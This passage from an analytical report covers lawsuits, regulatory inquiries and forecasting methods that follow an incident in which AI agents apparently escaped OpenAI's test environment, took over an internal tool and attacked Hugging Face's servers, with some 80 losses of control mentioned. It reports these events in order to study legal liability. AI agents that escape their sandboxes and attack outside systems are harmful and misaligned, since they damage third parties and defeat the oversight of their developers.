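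LASST is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't let private plaintiffs recover damages. It has asked for an injunction and its lawyers' fees, but not damages.

The suit is weakest on standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a sufficient stake in the dispute. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. LASST claims it lost staff time. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its employees diverted "dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the breach, and gave three briefings.

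That may be enough to sue in California. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court let an association of doctors sue the insurer Aetna because its staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to one of Aetna's policies. The court allowed an organisation to count resources spent protecting its existing mission, but not those spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it. OpenAI can argue that briefing regulators about AI accidents is LASST's ordinary work, or that LASST, a group of lawyers, was preparing to sue. If the judge agrees, OpenAI will win without a ruling on who is responsible for the agents, and forecasters will learn almost nothing about liability.

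Even with standing, LASST would have to prove knowledge, because the anti-hacking law covers only people who act "knowingly". LASST alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from pleading that the agents acted by themselves, but LASST would still need evidence of what people at the company knew. If OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, LASST will have to rely on wilful blindness, meaning that people at OpenAI deliberately avoided finding out. Paul Ohm described this difficulty to the Senate, and here it arises under a state law.

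The injunction LASST wants has a similar weakness. As quoted by Lotz, it would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. OpenAI says it didn't know about the July attack while it was happening, so this wording might not cover a repeat.

OpenAI called the breach "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### Why Hugging Face hasn't sued

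Hugging Face has a much stronger claim than LASST. It owned the servers, it can seek damages under the anti-hacking law, and it generally has three years to sue. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that his group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", wasn't acting. He attributed Hugging Face's inaction to "structural reasons".

The most plausible reasons Hugging Face hasn't sued OpenAI are commercial. Hugging Face hosts models and data for the whole AI industry, including OpenAI, and it may value that relationship more than a damages award. A lawsuit would also let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's own security. The two companies may even have settled privately, as Uber did with Elaine Herzberg's family within 11 days of her death. None of these explanations is confirmed. The victim of the deletion at PocketOS hasn't sued either, so the prominence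 of an agent failure seems to be a poor predictor of whether its victim will go to court.

In November several other nonprofits cited the breach in a broader suit against five AI companies. These nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and will have to show that they lost money or property.

### California's case

Unlike LASST, California can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without showing that it suffered a loss. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November, in the same court as LASST.

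Bonta's office had a history with OpenAI that few other authorities shared. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, says that Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier. In return, OpenAI had signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security.

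California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading users and the public about how safely it tests its models, and of creating a public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance is a harmful condition that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever created it to remove it. Local governments in California brought a public nuisance claim against makers of lead paint in a case that began in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

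A public nuisance order mainly remedies a danger that still exists, so a single attack that ended in July would be a poor basis for one. This probably explains why the California Attorney General describes so many other incidents and argues that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer or network connected to the internet.

California wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and the surrender of OpenAI's gains. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

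The penalty would depend on what the judge counts as a violation. The two defendants would owe a total of about $400,000 if each of the roughly 80 losses of control in the complaint counted, or $3.5 million if each of the 700 attacking agents did, and OpenAI could easily pay either amount.

Misleading statements could cost OpenAI far more, because California courts can count violations by how many times the public received a statement. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. A judge would be unlikely to go that high, but the state has a strong financial reason to concentrate on what OpenAI said. A large penalty in this case could therefore be for statements,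 as most penalties in robo-advice have been.

### Was the breach foreseeable?

Bonta mainly argues that nobody should treat the breach as a freak accident. He says OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and that they behaved unpredictably. He alleges that the company removed the safeguards its public models have, ran the models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", and then "ignored or missed" signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. He adds that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

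LASST's complaint alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool on 26 June. According to the complaint, OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

The case against OpenAI depends largely on what its staff understood on 5 July. If they knew that agents had escaped, restarting the tests two days later will be very hard to defend, but if they thought they were repairing an ordinary fault, they were at worst careless. California hasn't yet had to choose between alleging that staff ignored the escape and alleging that they missed it. Staff messages from early July could matter more than expert evidence about AI, as a programmer's testimony did in the Coscia trial.

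OpenAI has said publicly that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. The company points to its technical report, a separate independent report, its stronger safeguards and its warnings to affected organisations.

This answer would help if a judge compared OpenAI with a typical AI lab, because its competitors have had incidents too. It would hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because a company can hardly call an event unforeseeable while saying the whole industry knew about the problem. The later repairs are weak evidence of whether the July tests were reasonable, but they could matter to the injunction because OpenAI can argue that the danger has passed.

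California also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. Bonta subpoenaed the company in September and says he received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives this accusation as much prominence as the breach itself. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

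The obstruction allegation against OpenAI looks weaker than the one against Cruise. Cruise paid three penalties for giving officials accounts that left out the worst part of its crash. California mainly accuses OpenAI of handing over too little, and courts usually respond to that by ordering the company to produce more. The title page of the complaint cites only the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, so obstruction seems to be background rather than a separate claim. The lawsuit also gives the state another way to obtain the records.

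A defendant in a California court normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, so OpenAI didn't have to file its formal answer before mid-December.

### The FTC's investigation

American news outlets reported on 30 September that the FTC had confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Axios. These demands work much like subpoenas.

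The current FTC wants to see injured consumers, so a breach whose main victim was a technology company is an awkward case for it. The commission may find it easier to compare what the labs told their customers about safety with what the documents show.

### When the European Commission asked its questions

The European Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August, about three weeks after the breach. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

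Reports differ on when the Commission first used its new powers in response to the labs' incidents. According to Euractiv, the Commission sent its first demands to leading developers in August. These also covered copyright, and Virkkunen didn't name the companies. Stanciuc, following Bloomberg, says the Commission sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

Two speeches by Virkkunen help explain the difference. On 9 October she addressed the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent advisers. The European Commission had convened it that day to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she told the panel the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic of the requests was security, including whether models run in environments they can't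 escape.

On 14 October, in Dublin, she said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She again named no companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published the same day, named them.

The Commission most likely sent general questions to several leading developers in August and then, by mid-October, asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their breaches. Virkkunen's mention of "first" requests to providers around the world fits the August round. Bloomberg's sources describe more specific requests, in which the Commission asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. No public document gives the dates of the letters, so the Commission may instead have sent everything in August, and journalists may have learned only in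 October who had received it.

The score of a forecast depends on which event counts as the first enforcement action. The first known use of the Commission's new AI Act powers came in August, less than a month after they took effect. The first use clearly connected to what an agent did came to light on 14 October. Neither use opened formal proceedings, and on 24 November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

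Even if formal proceedings open in December or January, as Bloomberg's sources suggested on 4 December, a fine would take time. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the procedural rules, which have been in force since 10 August and cover the opening of proceedings, a company's written observations on preliminary findings and its access to the Commission's file. Similar steps under the Commission's other digital laws have taken from about a year to almost two.

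### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents both happened during testing, so the two companies have a strong argument that the Act didn't apply.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a developer has put an agent into service because the agent got out. His reading fits the wording, because putting something into service normally means supplying it for use, and OpenAI didn't supply these agents to anyone.

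An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The German site DseWiki may count as another European victim.

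The comparison works better as a policy argument than as a legal one. People outside a laboratory need the same protection whether or not the virus was for sale, but the Act's exemption depends on when the developer did the work, regardless of who was hurt. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape fits it poorly.

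Bloomberg's sources described a more promising argument, that the incidents could show that risk assessment failed during internal research. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. If Article 55 covers risks from development alone, the Commission doesn't have to prove that the escaped agents were ever on the market. It could argue that OpenAI, which already sells powerful models in Europe, mismanaged the risks of developing them.

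OpenAI could reply that this duty covers the models it sells and their development, not an experimental model it never released. The outcome would then depend on whether the model in the July tests was an early version of a product or separate research. Public accounts call it an "internal research model", which favours OpenAI, but labs often turn research models into products.

OpenAI could also object to the timing. The Commission's power to fine began only after the breach, and EU law generally forbids punishing conduct with a penalty that didn't exist at the time. The Commission could avoid this objection by focusing on safeguards that were still inadequate after 2 August, or on incomplete answers to its requests.

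Scannell's reading of the exemption itself seems better, but the Article 55 argument is open enough for the Commission to start proceedings on it without settling the point first. The EU's courts would normally decide only after the Commission had fined a company and the company had appealed, which could take years.

### How fast the law has moved

Times in the table run from 11 July, the second of the two dates LASST gives for the attack. Starting a day earlier or later would make no real difference.

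| Legal step | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports California's investigation | By 6 September | 57 |
| LASST sues | 29 September | 80 |
| Press reports that the FTC has confirmed its investigation | 30 September | 81 |
| FTC demands documents; Euronews reports the EU's requests | 14 October | 95 |
| California sues | 16 November | 128 |
| Commission opens formal proceedings | Not by 6 December | More than 148 |
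| Hugging Face sues | Not known by 6 December | More than 148 |
| Court ruling or penalty | None known by 6 December | More than 148 |

The incident lag, or time from the incident to legal action, was about 11 weeks for LASST and about 18 for California. Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors less than seven weeks after his crash, while the lawsuit over the fatal Tesla crash in Key Largo was filed about two years after the crash. Nilsson is an imperfect comparison for LASST because the car had hit him. The closest equivalent would be a suit by Hugging Face, which has not sued in the more than 21 weeks since the breach, so its lag is still censored. As in Nilsson's case, the first lawsuits over the breach came before the developer had sold the system involved.

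California took 18 weeks to file a complaint, while the two years or more that were typical in trading and robo-advice measure the time to a penalty. California might still take years to win anything. Cruise is a better comparison. The state suspended Cruise's permits after 22 days, and the first penalty came at nine months, so California would have to settle with OpenAI by about April 2027 to match that timing.

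OpenAI's openness also helped LASST sue quickly. LASST filed 34 days after OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports, and it drew much of its account of the attack from them. Most private claimants won't have this advantage, because few companies will publish anything similar after an agent deletes a customer's files or buys the wrong goods. Eleven weeks is therefore a reasonable guide to how soon someone will sue over a notorious breach with a published investigation, but it is much too short for ordinary agent failures.

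## Predictions and betting markets on AI legal cases

Nobody seems to have published a forecast before July 2026 that a state would sue over what AI agents did. People were already betting on other AI legal cases, and some of those questions have since closed. The results are too few to judge the forecasters, but the questions had problems that would also make a forecast about a real fine or judgment unreliable.

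Most of these forecasts come from three websites. On Polymarket, traders use real money to buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 14 cents implies a probability of about 14%. Manifold works in a similar way with play money. Metaculus combines the probabilities its users submit, without any trading.

### Would an AI agent sue a human?

Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days, Polymarket traders were betting on whether one of its agents would sue a human by 28 February. The obvious answer was no, because American law doesn't recognise software as a party that can sue.

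Polymarket's price on an AI agent suing a human swung widely. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* reported a rise from 19% to 45% within a day, and The AI Times' *Polymarket Bets Surge on AI Agent Lawsuit by End of February* (2026) gave about 40% on 1 February. MEXC's *Polymarket Gives 70% Odds That an AI Agent Will Sue a Human* put the price at 70%, while PredictLab's *The Silicon Litigant* (2026) put it at 14%, after an earlier high of nearly 60%. Wallstreetcn's *How far is it from AI agents suing humans?* (2026) reported that it had reached 100% at one point.

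A Polymarket question would resolve to "Yes" if a lawsuit filed in a US court named a Moltbook agent as the plaintiff and a human as the defendant, according to the rules on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. A person could file the lawsuit on the agent's behalf, and it would count even if the court later dismissed it because software can't sue.

The market drew 1,372 traders and about $663,000 in volume. The last recorded trades priced "Yes" at 99.9 cents, so the question almost certainly resolved to "Yes". But a price isn't an official resolution, and the filing that decided the question remains unidentified. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) reported "what appeared to be a lawsuit against a human" on 2 February and called it a stunt, but named no court or parties. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* mentions another widely shared "lawsuit", over unpaid overtime and emotional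 distress, which seems to have been only a post on Moltbook.

The rules were flawed because a trader could cheaply cause the event. Filing a small claim in an American court often costs less than $100. Someone who bought 10,000 "Yes" shares at 14 cents would have paid $1,400, and could then have filed a hopeless claim in an agent's name and collected $10,000. There is no public evidence that anyone did this, but traders pointed out the possibility at the time. The rules were detailed but too easy to satisfy, though The AI Times called them "deliberately vague". It also told holders of "No" shares to "sleep well", even though it had listed a publicity stunt among the possible routes to "Yes".

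The price therefore partly measured the chance that somebody would choose to fill in a form, but people still treated it as evidence about the law. On 12 February, in CyberWire's *Another week, another AI story* (2026), Ben Yelin, a lawyer at the University of Maryland, cited the market as a sign that such a suit was "more likely than not".

Tampering is a problem for prediction markets in general. Readers of Schneier's *Hacking Polymarket* (2026) discussed people aiming hair dryers at weather sensors and intimidating journalists. A lawsuit is even easier to arrange than a false temperature reading, because anyone may file one.

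### Three other questions

In *Will an AI provider be sued*, Manifold traders bet on whether someone in the United States would sue an AI provider over "the actions taken by their AI" by the end of 2025. The question's example was GPT-4 injuring somebody with a robot arm. On 3 November 2025, the price was 74%.

One commenter argued that the event had already happened. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI in Georgia over false statements that ChatGPT made about him, and on 19 May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. OpenAI's win didn't disqualify the case, because the rules only required enough merit for a court to consider it seriously. But ChatGPT had only produced text, as Google's AI did in the Munich case, and hadn't taken any action.

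If the commenter was right, the price should have been close to 100% since May. If the commenter was wrong, somebody would have had to bring a new case and show that it had merit in the remaining eight weeks, so the price should have been much lower. A price of 74% makes most sense as a guess about how the author would interpret the question. The rules also contradicted themselves by requiring a settlement, trial or other resolution and then saying that the case needn't be resolved by the deadline.

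The Manifold market on the lawsuit had only 21 traders. *A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement* describes another thinly traded Manifold market, where bets worth about $3 were enough to make the price spike. The lawsuit question's final resolution is unconfirmed, so nobody can fairly score the 74% forecast.

The clearest result is from Metaculus' *By 2021 will there be a court case*, which was about whether a court would test if a program could be the sole partner in a US limited liability company. Some legal scholars had argued that such an arrangement might be possible. The 100 forecasters gave a 12% chance of a court case, and the question resolved "No". Somebody could have brought a stunt case here too, but nobody stood to win money by doing so.

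Almost nothing could make Polymarket's *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?* resolve to "Yes", which is the opposite of the Moltbook question's fault. American prosecutors would have to charge the AI itself, not the company behind it, so an indictment of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach wouldn't have counted. The price was 9% in May 2026, which may reflect the risk of an odd resolution as much as any real prospect of a charge. The question stays open until 31 December.

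### Gartner's count of deaths

The research firm Gartner predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 1,000 by the end of 2026, and later raised the figure to 2,000. With less than four weeks left, no known public count supports either number. The prediction would be hard to disprove, though, because the total depends on what counts as a claim.

A "claim" could mean a lawsuit, an individual claimant or a lawyer's letter demanding money. The Workday case is one lawsuit, but more than 15,000 applicants have joined it. A single large case over deaths could therefore take the total past 2,000 if each family's claim were counted separately. "Death by AI" could also cover a suicide after conversations with a chatbot, a crash on Autopilot or a missed diagnosis. Whoever counts the claims would have to decide whether an allegation is enough or whether someone must prove that the AI caused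 the death.

Existing research can't answer the question. *Visible to the Court* (2026) examines how AI appears in US federal court opinions, using a language model to label each party as an AI user, owner or subject. The labels are a sensible way to sort cases, but counting federal opinions would undercount claims, because judges don't write opinions in every case and many claims go to state courts. Both lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach are in a California state court, so a search of federal opinions would miss them.

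### What commentators expected in February

Yelin also said on his podcast that the legal system was unprepared for an agent that caused harm without any human intending it, and that he didn't expect states to "take this on right away" with new liability rules. He imagined an owner arguing that the agent had acted on its own behalf. California had barred that argument in civil cases six weeks earlier, but his concern was partly about criminal charges, and the ban is little help there.

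Yelin may have been right that most states would be slow to legislate, but LASST and California sued OpenAI that autumn anyway, mainly under older laws. Yelin gave no probability or deadline, so his prediction can't be scored.

The article that MEXC reposted came closer. It suggested that a legal advocacy group, a researcher or a law firm would engineer a test case to make a court consider who is legally responsible for an AI agent. This was roughly right about the kind of plaintiff, since LASST, a legal advocacy group, sued on 29 September. But the article also cited the Moltbook price as evidence that the first legal fight between an agent and a human might be only weeks away, which was about seven months too early. In its scenario, an agent would sue a human, whereas LASST sued the company that ran the agents.

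### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event's true chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

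| Question and source of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook agent sues a human (PredictLab) | 14% | Almost certainly yes | 0.74 |
| The same (The AI Times) | 40% | Almost certainly yes | 0.36 |
| The same (MEXC) | 70% | Almost certainly yes | 0.09 |
| AI as sole partner in a company (Metaculus) | 12% | No | 0.01 |
| AI provider sued over its AI's actions (Manifold) | 74% | Unconfirmed | 0.07 if yes, 0.55 if no |
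| AI charged with a crime (Polymarket) | 9% | Open | 0.01 if no, 0.83 if yes |

Only the Moltbook and Metaculus questions have outcomes clear enough to score. Using the 14% price for Moltbook, their average Brier score is 0.38, which is worse than forecasting 50% both times. Using the 70% price, it is 0.05, which looks excellent, so the result depends almost entirely on which day's price is used. A fair test would fix the day in advance, for example four weeks before the deadline, or average the price over the whole period.

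Even a properly chosen price wouldn't establish skill on so few questions. A forecaster who gives 12% to many events, 12% of which happen, scores 0.014 on most of them and 0.774 on the rest, for an average of about 0.106. Metaculus's good score is therefore what any 12% forecast earns when the event doesn't happen. If a rival had said 40%, the "No" would be only about 1.5 times as likely under Metaculus's forecast as under the rival's. Eight such questions, all ending in "No", would be needed to favour 12% by more than 20 to 1.

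### Who decides, and on what date

A forecaster can also predict an event correctly and still lose the bet because of how the market resolves the question. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*, traders had bet that the company Strategy would sell some of its bitcoin by 31 May 2026. They allege in their complaint that Strategy disclosed in an SEC filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin during the period. Polymarket resolved the question to "No" after posting a clarification that, according to the traders, required public confirmation by the deadline. The same dispute could easily have arisen over the Dutch fine on Uber, which also had two dates.

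The platforms also differ in who decides outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that Kalshi, another real-money market, has a staff member apply the rules. On Polymarket, disputed outcomes sometimes depend on anonymous cryptocurrency traders arguing in an online chatroom, according to Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025).

Small differences in a question's wording can affect forecasts more than forecasters' knowledge does. A later *Mantic Monday* column compared two questions about whether the 2026 American midterm elections would be free and fair. Manifold's price implied a 59% chance, while Metaculus's forecast was 92%. Metaculus had specified that isolated problems noted by observers needn't prevent a "Yes", which probably explains much of the gap.

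### A question that avoids these faults

A better question about AI agents could read: "Will a court or public authority in the United States or the European Union order OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, to pay at least $100,000 over what one of its AI agents did?" It would need these rules:

| Rule | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| The agent must have carried out a series of actions, such as running code or buying goods, without a person approving each one. Text alone doesn't count. | A defamation case like Walters's deciding the question |
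| Fines, civil penalties, damages and settlements approved by a court or authority count. Complaints and investigations don't. | Someone filing a hopeless lawsuit to win a bet |
| The order must rest at least partly on what the agent did, not only on adverts or on answers to officials. | A marketing penalty passing for a penalty over conduct |
| The date on the order decides, provided that the order is public by 31 March 2028. | A dispute like the one over Strategy's bitcoin |
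| A later appeal or reversal doesn't change the answer. | The question staying open for years |
| A named referee with no money at stake decides doubtful cases, and nobody may change the rules once forecasting begins. | A clarification that changes the question afterwards |

California's lawsuit is a good test of this wording because it concerns both the breach and OpenAI's statements about safety. If the parties settled for a single sum, the order might not specify what the money was for. The rules should therefore add that an order that gives no reasons should be judged by the complaint it settles. A California settlement would then count because the breach is central to the complaint, even if most of the money was for OpenAI's public statements.

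## Calculating when and where the next firsts will come

Forecasters can use the lags from trading, robo-advice, driving and digital law to estimate a probability for a clearly worded question, but the estimate depends heavily on which past cases they include.

### Pooling the past cases

Reference class forecasting means predicting from the record of similar past cases, not from the details of the new case. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar cases, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and then compares the new case with that distribution.

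Most of the evidence for the method comes from construction. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, covers 61 studies. In one, the method improved cost forecasts for 420 finished buildings in Turkey. In another, on transport projects in Iceland, it offered no clear advantage, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already good. Critics object that the method projects past results forward without accounting for what caused them. That is a problem here because the Digital Markets Act and New York City's hiring law had very different enforcers.

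The sample is also small. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric dam, recommends a sample of at least 20 to 30 past projects. Fourteen penalties involving the earlier technologies have a usable incident lag: six in algorithmic trading, seven against robo-advisers, and Cruise's first. The sample for the rule lag is nine laws: the six digital laws and three American financial rules (the Market Access Rule, the ban on spoofing and the Marketing Rule).

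| Pooled lag | Cases | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of conduct to penalty | 14 | 27 months | Middle half: 20 to about 40 months |
| The same, accidents only (Cruise, Knight, Infinium, Credit Suisse) | 4 | 18 months | All: 9 to 26 months |
| Rule enforceable to first penalty | 9 laws, 2 of them censored | 26 months | Middle half: 13.5 to 27 months |

Adding the lag for the full pool of cases to July 2026, when Hugging Face was breached, gives a forecast of October 2028 for a penalty on OpenAI. Using only the accidents gives January 2028. Both dates assume that a penalty will come, because both lags were calculated only from cases that ended in one.

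### Including laws that have produced no penalty

Two of the nine laws had produced no known penalty when observation stopped. The usual way to include such censored cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which dates from 1958. Breheny, who teaches survival analysis at the University of Iowa, calls it by far the most common approach. It estimates S(*t*), the share of cases still waiting for the event after time *t*:

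S(*t*) = ∏(1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*)

The product covers every time up to *t* at which at least one law had its first penalty. At each of those times, *dᵢ* is the number of laws that had their first penalty, and *nᵢ* is the number still under observation without a penalty just before. A censored law counts in *nᵢ* until its observation ends.

| Months since the law became enforceable | Digital laws still waiting | First penalty under | Share still waiting afterwards |
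|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | GDPR | 5/6 = 83% |
| 13.5 | 5 | Digital Markets Act | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 26 | 4 | California Consumer Privacy Act | 67% × 3/4 = 50% |
| 27 | 3 | Digital Services Act | 50% × 2/3 = 33% |

The estimate then stays at 33%, because neither of the two remaining laws has a known penalty. If a forecaster dropped those two, the estimate would fall to zero at 27 months, as if every new law were certain to produce a penalty by then.

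Censoring mattered more on 1 January 2025, when only the GDPR and California's privacy act had produced significant penalties. Those two lags were 8 and 26 months, so their median is 17. But the Digital Markets Act had gone 10 months without a significant penalty, the Digital Services Act 16, New York's law 18 and California's bot law 66. With these included, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of laws still without a significant penalty falls to 5/6 at 8 months. Only two laws remained in the calculation at 26 months, and one of them produced its penalty then, so the estimate falls to 5/6 × 1/2 = 42%. The median was therefore 26 months, the same as it is with two more years of data.

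The method assumes that the date observation ended is unrelated to when a penalty would have come. That is roughly true here, because most of the cut-off dates are when somebody last checked. The larger weakness is that there are only six laws. Two of them led to a penalty within 16 months, and a standard 95% interval for that share runs from about 4% to 78%.

### The first AI Act fine

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By 6 December, about four months later, it had not fined any. A forecaster who knew nothing else could estimate the chance of a fine with Laplace's rule of succession. After *S* successes in *n* trials, the estimated chance of success in the next trial is (*S* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

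The original rule breaks down when there are no natural trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If the decade is one trial, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. If it is ten one-year trials, the chance is 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. Taking that limit gives a version for time. After *T* months without the event, the chance that it happens in the next *t* months is

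*t*/(*T* + *t*)

For a first AI Act fine in the next 12 months, this gives 12/(4 + 12) = 75%.

That is much too high. The same formula gives a 50% chance of a fine within the next four months, by about 11 April 2027, but the Commission hasn't opened proceedings yet, and the procedure takes time after that. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings in writing, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and sets no deadline for the decision.

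Two of the rule's assumptions make it unreliable here. First, it treats the hazard rate (the chance per month of a fine, given that there hasn't been one yet) as constant, but the real rate is close to zero until the procedure is complete. Second, it adds one imaginary success to the record so that an event that has never happened doesn't get a probability of zero. When the record is short, that imaginary success largely determines the answer. One week after the powers began, the rule would have given a 98% chance of a fine within a year. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Both conditions apply here, though the mismatch between four months of observation and a twelve-month forecast is smaller than in the one-week example.

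The six earlier digital laws are a fair test of the rule. None had produced a significant penalty four months in, so the rule would have given each a 75% chance of producing one over the following year. Only two did. The rule's average Brier score is 0.40, worse than the 0.25 from giving every law a 50% chance.

Sevilla and Erdil recommend using any available background information to choose a better starting point. One simple way is to replace the imaginary success with the reference class's median wait, *M*. The formula becomes *t*/(*M* + *T* + *t*), which gives an even chance of the event in the first *M* months. With the 26-month median, the chance of a fine in the next year is 12/(26 + 4 + 12) = 29%.

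| Reference class or method | Chance of a first AI Act fine in the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, counting from the power to fine (August 2026) | 75% |
| Three EU laws (GDPR, Digital Markets Act, Digital Services Act) | 67% |
| The two of those that the Commission enforces itself | 50% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from the start of the duties (August 2025) | 43% |
| Six digital laws | 33% |
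| Nine laws, with the American financial rules | 33% |
| Laplace's rule adjusted with the 26-month median | 29% |

Counting from August 2025 is hard to defend, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone for the first 12 months. It is harder to decide whether to use the three EU laws or all six. The EU laws are more similar to the AI Act, but France's data-protection authority, not the Commission, imposed the fast GDPR fine.

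No proceedings are open, which is the most useful fact here, and none of these percentages account for it. The Commission took about 13 months from opening a case to fining Apple and Meta, and almost two years to fine X. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027, the same timelines would put a fine in February 2028 or around the end of that year. To issue a fine by December 2027, the Commission would have to move faster than it did in either case. Those cases were also the first to finish under their laws, so they may show the Commission at its quickest.

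The European Commission has few people to enforce the EU AI Act and little legal pressure to act quickly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff. Under its procedural rules, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of about ten years.

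The first interim order could come sooner than the first fine. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order urgent interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement looks likely at first sight. It could do so within weeks of another large breach.

### When an incident has to come first

No lag can date a lawsuit over something that hasn't happened yet. An incident model handles this by multiplying how often incidents occur by how often they lead to action. If *r* harmful incidents occur each month and a share *q* of them lead to a legal action, the expected number of actions in *t* months is *r* × *q* × *t*. If incidents arrive independently, the chance of at least one action is

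P = 1 − exp(−*r*·*q*·*t*)

Kumar and colleagues' agent registry lists 34 harmful failures of software agents in about 56 months, or 0.6 a month. About 3% of such failures have led to a lawsuit. These rates imply a 19% chance of a new lawsuit over a new incident over 12 months (1 − exp(−0.6 × 0.03 × 12)).

The 19% estimate is very uncertain because the 95% interval for *q* runs from about 0.1% to 15%, which gives a chance anywhere from under 1% to 66%. The incident rate is also uncertain, and is probably too low because it averages in years when hardly anyone used agents. With two public incidents a month and *q* still at 3%, the chance is 51%.

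*r* and *q* must also describe the same kind of incident. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. Counting all incidents instead of only public ones would roughly triple *r* for OpenAI. But few people sue over incidents they have never heard of, so *q* would have to fall by almost the same factor.

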